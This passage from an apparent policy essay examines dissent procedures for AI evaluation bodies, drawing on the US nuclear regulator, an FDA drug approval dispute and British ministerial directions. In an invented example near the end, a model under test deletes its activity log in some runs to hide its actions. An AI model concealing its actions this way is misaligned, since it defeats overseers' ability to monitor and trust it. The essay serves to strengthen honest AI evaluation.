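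A custodian could reduce this drawback by confirming an evaluator's work in confidence to a prospective employer. It could also publish the evaluators' names after, say, two years, if they agreed. By then the model would be obsolete and the developer would have less reason to be angry. Evaluators could meanwhile publish their testing methods under their own names, although that would make their later anonymous work easier to recognize.

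Letting each evaluator choose whether to sign would work badly in a small team, because if five of the six sign, everyone knows who the sixth is. The team would have to decide together before testing began, and if any member wanted to stay anonymous, none could sign.

Compulsory naming will also lead some people to refuse the work. In the first *BMJ* trial, asking reviewers to be named raised the share who declined by 12 percentage points. If the same share of METR's 25 technical staff refused to sign a report about a developer, METR would lose about three of them for that assessment. Walsh and colleagues found that reviewers who refused to be named wrote worse reviews than the others, so losing them might do a journal little harm. But an AI evaluation body might lose the only person who knows how to run a particular test.

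## Documented dissent

An evaluator who disagrees with the final version of a finding can officially record the disagreement, and someone in authority has to answer it. A superior can still override the evaluator, but the record preserves the original finding and the superior has to defend the change. In the model of the evaluator's choice, this raises q, the chance that someone exposes a softened report.

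Filing a dissent also shows managers exactly who is objecting. In the original example, raising q to 0.3 was enough to produce a full report, but that benefit disappears if filing also raises the chance of retaliation from 30% to above 37.5%. The value of a dissent procedure therefore depends heavily on how likely its users are to face retaliation.

### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has two formal procedures for dissent. Staff use non-concurrence to object to a draft and a differing professional opinion to object to a position the agency has adopted. Two directives, NRC (2020) and NRC (2023), set out most of the rules. The agency introduced much shorter time targets in March 2026.

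| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft, or whose approval it needs | Nearly all employees, and contractors |
| Who examines it | A coordinator | A panel, normally of three |
| Who decides | The manager above the official who will sign the document | The head of the office that issued the document, or a deputy |
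| Usual time before 2026 | 59 business days | Target of 135 business days, which the NRC often missed |
| Target since March 2026 | 11 to 15 business days | 11 to 21 business days |
| Appeal | None, but the employee can file a differing professional opinion later | To the agency's top manager or the commissioners, for employees only |
| Publication | If the employee asks and managers agree | The same |

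In a non-concurrence, the employee fills in a form with the reasons for objecting and a proposed alternative. The employee's supervisor adds comments, the coordinator writes an evaluation, and the form goes to everyone who has already approved the draft. They can then withdraw their approval, for example if they had missed the problem. Except in rare cases, nobody can issue the document until the deciding manager has signed the form.

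An employee can also ask to have their name taken off the draft. That is less trouble for everyone, but it doesn't create a formal dissent, and nobody has to answer it.

The panel for a differing professional opinion has some protection against bias. Its chair is a senior manager, normally from another office, and one member comes from a list the objector supplies. Before starting, the panel agrees on a written summary of the issues with the objector, so it can't easily answer a weaker argument than the one the objector made. It is also supposed to ignore the objector's motives. But the head of the office, who decides whether their own staff got something wrong, isn't bound by the panel's report.

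### Faster answers

The NRC's old targets for answering staff dissent were far too slow for urgent questions. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), by Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator. The NRC extended this, eventually to 62 days, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. The agency's target for answering them was 135 business days, or about six months, so the 62 days could have ended long before an answer was due.

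The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, recommended quicker decisions and less effort on objections that matter little for safety. Under a 2024 law, the NRC already had to move in this direction. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now ranks each objection by its safety importance and frees the people who examine it from their other work. Mike King, the NRC's top manager, said the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

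There is little evidence for that yet. The NRC tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average, but apparently not on a differing professional opinion. The panel alone used to have 75 business days to write its report, whereas the new target allows at most 21 for the whole process. Having the panel work full time will save a lot of time, but a complicated engineering dispute may still need more than 21 days. The change is still probably an improvement for urgent cases, since an answer within 21 business days would have come while the Palo Verde reactor was running under its extension.

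### How often dissent changes a decision

Staff seldom use either procedure. NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* charts filings up to 2019, on scales that stop at 25 non-concurrences and 10 differing professional opinions a year. King put the recent total for both at about ten a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions.

The NRC doesn't seem to have published a count of how many objections changed a decision, but individual cases show that objectors sometimes win. After an illegal shipment of radioactive waste from the Columbia plant in Washington State, an NRC employee objected that the agency had accepted an inadequate review by the plant's owner. An NRC panel upheld at least one of the employee's objections and could not understand why inspectors had found part of the owner's review appropriate (NRC, *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report*,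 2018).

Winning the argument may not change the result, however. Lochbaum's article on Palo Verde sums up the agency's answer to the objectors in its subtitle, "Why You Are Right, but Wrong." More recently, NRC staff recorded a non-concurrence over a plan to change how inspectors decide which problems are too minor to pursue. In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved what appears to be the same change. They at least knew that someone had objected, because a non-concurrence form must accompany any document that goes to them.

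In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, Harrison (2018) reports that interviewees broadly agreed the agency should keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff would still get a formal answer. Harrison also argues that the number of filings is a poor measure of success. That is right, because a fall could mean that staff settle more disputes informally or that they have become afraid to file. But it makes the missing count of changed decisions more important, since an employee considering whether to risk a good relationship with a manager would reasonably want to know how often filing helps.

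### What happened to the people who filed

The NRC has asked its staff about dissent many times, and many of them expected it to hurt their careers. In 1994, some called filing a differing opinion "suicidal to your career." By 2015, 77% of staff thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 45% in 1998, according to a study the agency released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). But about a third still thought that using the formal procedures harmed a person's career. About 15% would not use them, and 82% of that group (about 12% of all respondents) gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

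These surveys are more reliable than the Union of Concerned Scientists' surveys of scientists at other agencies, because nearly 80% of NRC staff typically replied. But they cover all staff, most of whom had never filed a dissent.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) surveyed employees who had filed objections. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75% of participants in one such survey said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. Documents released in 2018 describe similar surveys, in which many filers said they had suffered consequences such as losing work or missing chances for promotion. The NRC blacked out the percentages, arguing that so few people had answered that readers might identify them.

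In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) published a leaked copy of one of the study's blacked-out pages. Everyone who had filed a differing professional opinion and answered the 2016 survey reported a negative consequence. Lochbaum acknowledges that this may have been only one person. The percentages for 2013 suggest nine respondents that year.

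Performance ratings are better evidence than these surveys because they don't rely on anyone's impressions. The NRC's inspector general checked them in 2010 and found that several employees' scores fell in the rating period right after they filed a non-concurrence, but couldn't show that filing caused the drop. The inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers make clear what they expected from the process.

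The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* describes an inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California who filed several non-concurrences about earthquake risks. The inspector then faced multiple investigations, none of which found wrongdoing. This is an advocacy group's account, but the NRC's own study counted about five formal reports of reprisal in three years and suggested that employees might be afraid to file one.

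Both directives prohibit reprisals, but this evidence shows that such a rule isn't enough to convince staff that filing is safe. It doesn't show that the NRC routinely punishes dissent. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 report, also treats retaliation as a problem at the State Department, which has its own dissent procedure.

### Eteplirsen

The fullest public record of a dissent at the FDA concerns eteplirsen, an earlier Sarepta treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It helps some patients make dystrophin, a muscle protein they lack. The FDA approved it in September 2016 after Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, overruled its reviewers.

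The reviewers had two main objections. Sarepta's main study involved only 12 boys and relied largely on comparing them with patients from outside the trial, who might have differed in other ways. The drug also produced very little dystrophin. In the most careful measurements, the average level rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal after 48 weeks. A committee of outside advisers voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the main study had not shown that the drug worked.

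Woodcock used accelerated approval, which requires only that a drug affect an indirect measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit. She argued that even a small amount of dystrophin might help and that the FDA should be flexible about a rare, fatal disease with no good treatment.

In July, Ellis Unger, a senior official who oversaw the review team, appealed. He called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo" and complained that Woodcock had decided before the reviewers finished. The appeal went to a board under Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, who shared Unger's doubts about the evidence. In September the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgment, and the FDA approved the drug three days later.

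The FDA published Woodcock's memo, Unger's appeal, the board's report and Califf's decision together. The documents describe a meeting at which Woodcock said that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and might otherwise run out of money to study its drugs. The company's finances might matter to a decision about whether patients will have a drug to try in five years, but readers could judge that argument only because the dissent had put it on the record.

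Later evidence has done little to support Woodcock's optimism. European regulators refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. The FDA required Sarepta to complete a further trial by 2021, but the company still hadn't reported results by late 2025. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of two similar drugs had missed its main goal. Anyone who shared the reviewers' doubts would have expected that result, though it doesn't prove that eteplirsen fails, because the other drugs target different mutations.

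Unger lost the appeal but remained a senior FDA official for years. That is encouraging, but he was already senior when he filed it, and a junior evaluator might not be as safe. The record didn't prevent Peter Marks from overriding reviewers on another Sarepta treatment seven years later. It was mainly useful to outsiders, who could see what each side had argued and check those arguments against later results.

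### Making the superior sign

The British government has a procedure that puts more of the burden on the person who overrides an objection. The top official in each department is personally answerable to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the official considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The minister must then either drop the plan or sign the order and take responsibility for the decision. The official sends a copy of the signed order to the National Audit Office, which passes it to a parliamentary committee, and the government normally publishes it.

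A direction makes clear who decided, even if the official didn't win the argument and the minister's own argument is weak. It also prevents a superior from ignoring an objection, because the money can't be spent without a signature.

UK ministers do sign directions overruling officials' objections to spending, and some of their warnings look right in hindsight. In 2015 ministers ordered a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company over an official's objection, and the charity closed within days of receiving the money. In 2022 the Home Office's top official doubted that a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people to justify its cost, but the home secretary signed a direction to proceed. The next government cancelled the plan and said it had cost £700 million and sent four volunteers to Rwanda.

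Requests are rare, again partly because officials fear the consequences. The National Audit Office reported in 2016 that top officials seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, in part because doing so could damage their careers.

An AI safety institute could adopt only the signature requirement from this procedure. If a minister or director wanted to remove an adverse finding that the lead evaluator stood by, they would have to sign an order naming the finding, and the institute would send a copy to a legislative committee. This would suit Britain's institute because its parent department already uses directions for spending. At CAISI, an informal White House suggestion to remove such a finding would have no effect unless it became a written order.

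### Dissent inside AI evaluation bodies

None of the main AI evaluation bodies appears to have published a procedure for an evaluator who disagrees with the body's own report. Transluce's right to appeal to OpenAI's leadership doesn't help a Transluce employee whose manager has accepted OpenAI's view. In the United States, a May 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to provide for dissenting scientific viewpoints, which should cover CAISI. It doesn't specify a form, a deadline or anyone who must reply.

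METR is good at recording its disagreements with developers, but it says much less about disagreements among its own staff, since its assessments mostly give one shared judgment. When METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's speedup, every author might have believed roughly that, or one might have thought 60% and another 100%. A legislator would want to know which, because the second case means that experts who saw the same confidential evidence disagreed about what it showed.

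Small teams may settle disagreements by talking, and a formal procedure can seem insulting to colleagues who get on well. But friendliness also makes it awkward to be the only person who objects, especially a week before publication. A short dissent form that everyone expects to see used occasionally would make objecting feel more ordinary.

The NRC's three-person panels would be too large for these organizations. Three people would be 12% of METR's technical staff, and some of the remaining staff would have worked on the disputed report. One reviewer who neither edited the draft nor negotiates with the developer would be enough for most disputes, with an outside expert for the most serious.

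### A minimum dissent record

The NRC's forms are a good starting point. The cover sheet in NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* has boxes for whether the employee finally agreed, partly agreed or still objected, and whether the employee wants the record to be public. An AI evaluation body could use a form of two pages or so, containing at least:

1. the disputed finding as the evaluator wrote it, and the version due for publication
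2. the test results and other evidence behind the objection, with enough detail for a colleague to find them
3. what readers would wrongly believe if the change stood
4. the wording the evaluator wants, and what evidence would persuade the evaluator to withdraw the objection
5. who asked for the change, including anyone at the developer
6. a signed and dated reply to each point from a named person who did not make the change
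7. the outcome, and whether the evaluator accepts it
8. a version for publication, with the reason for anything left out

The fourth item makes the dissent easier to resolve because it separates disputes about evidence from disputes about tone. The fifth item would let an investigator compare the form with the log of contacts between the developer and the evaluator's superiors.

In an invented example, an evaluation body tests whether a model hides its actions, and the model deletes its activity log in 12 of 200 runs. On day 23 of a 30-day window, the developer points out that 50 of the runs accidentally included an instruction to free up disk space. Nine of the 12 deletions came from those runs. The next day, the team leader removes the whole finding and writes that the tests produced no reliable evidence of concealment.

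The evaluator who ran the tests files a dissent on day 25, accepting that the nine deletions don't count but objecting to dropping the other three, which happened in 150 sound runs, a rate of 2%. With so few cases, the true rate in such tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%. The evaluator also wants the report to warn that a model doing 10,000 tasks a day might delete 200 logs. The evaluator would withdraw the objection if another 150 sound runs produced no deletions, since at a true rate of 2% this would happen only about 5% of the time.

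There isn't time for another 150 runs. On day 27 the organization's deputy director, who had no part in the draft, upholds the first point and rejects the second. The tests deliberately tempted the model to hide its actions, so they can't show how often it would do so in ordinary work. On day 30 the report gives the three deletions beside its main conclusion, with this note:

> One evaluator objected when we removed these cases, and we have restored them. The evaluator also proposed an estimate for ordinary use, which we have not included because the tests were designed to provoke this behavior.

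The developer was right about the nine runs, the team leader overreacted, and the evaluator went too far with the 200 logs. Readers can see most of this from the note, which doesn't reveal any trade secrets or the evaluator's name.

If the developer can redact the report, it must agree in advance to publication of the note of dissent. The contract should always let the evaluation body disclose that someone dissented and from which conclusion, even if the developer can redact the evidence.

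### Delay, neglect and misuse

The NRC usually can't issue a draft that has drawn a non-concurrence until someone has answered it. This gives managers a reason to take the objection seriously, but it would be a bad rule for AI evaluation. Delaying the report usually wouldn't delay the model's release, so it would only keep the findings from the public for longer. Even the NRC's new minimum of 11 business days would use up half of a 30-day window. An AI evaluation body should have to reply within two or three days. If it can't, it should publish the report on time with the unanswered dissent attached and add the reply later.

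An archived dissent does little to expose a softened report. The NRC keeps files on differing professional opinions for 30 years, but the official who signs a disputed document can usually choose whether to mention a non-concurrence in it. If the objector later agrees, the document doesn't mention the objection. People read the eteplirsen memos because they were published with a controversial approval. A dissent about an AI model should appear next to the conclusion it disputes and go directly to whoever can act on it, such as the developer's board or a government considering restrictions.

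Developers could also exploit dissents. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer might file one arguing that a harsh report is unfair, and the developer could quote it to suggest that even the evaluators disagreed. Banning such dissents would be wrong, because some harsh reports are unfair. The same rules should apply whether a dissent calls a report too harsh or too lenient, so an evaluator who has been discussing a job with the developer would have to step aside before filing.

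Publishing the evaluator's name should be optional. Omitting it would do little to hide a member of a small embedded team from the developer, but it would help hide them from other people. The NRC lets an employee file a differing professional opinion through a manager who keeps the name secret, and the custodian of evaluators' names could file dissents for AI evaluators in the same way.

Finally, evaluation bodies should track what happens after someone files a dissent, which the NRC apparently has not done. Each year they could publish how many dissents they received, how many changed a report and how long the replies took. Someone outside the organization should also check the ratings, pay and assignments of the people who filed, one and two years later. One organization might have only two or three cases, too few to publish without identifying people, but several could pool their figures.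 Evaluators would then have some evidence about whether dissent was safe, whereas NRC staff have had to guess from rumors and a page of blacked-out percentages.
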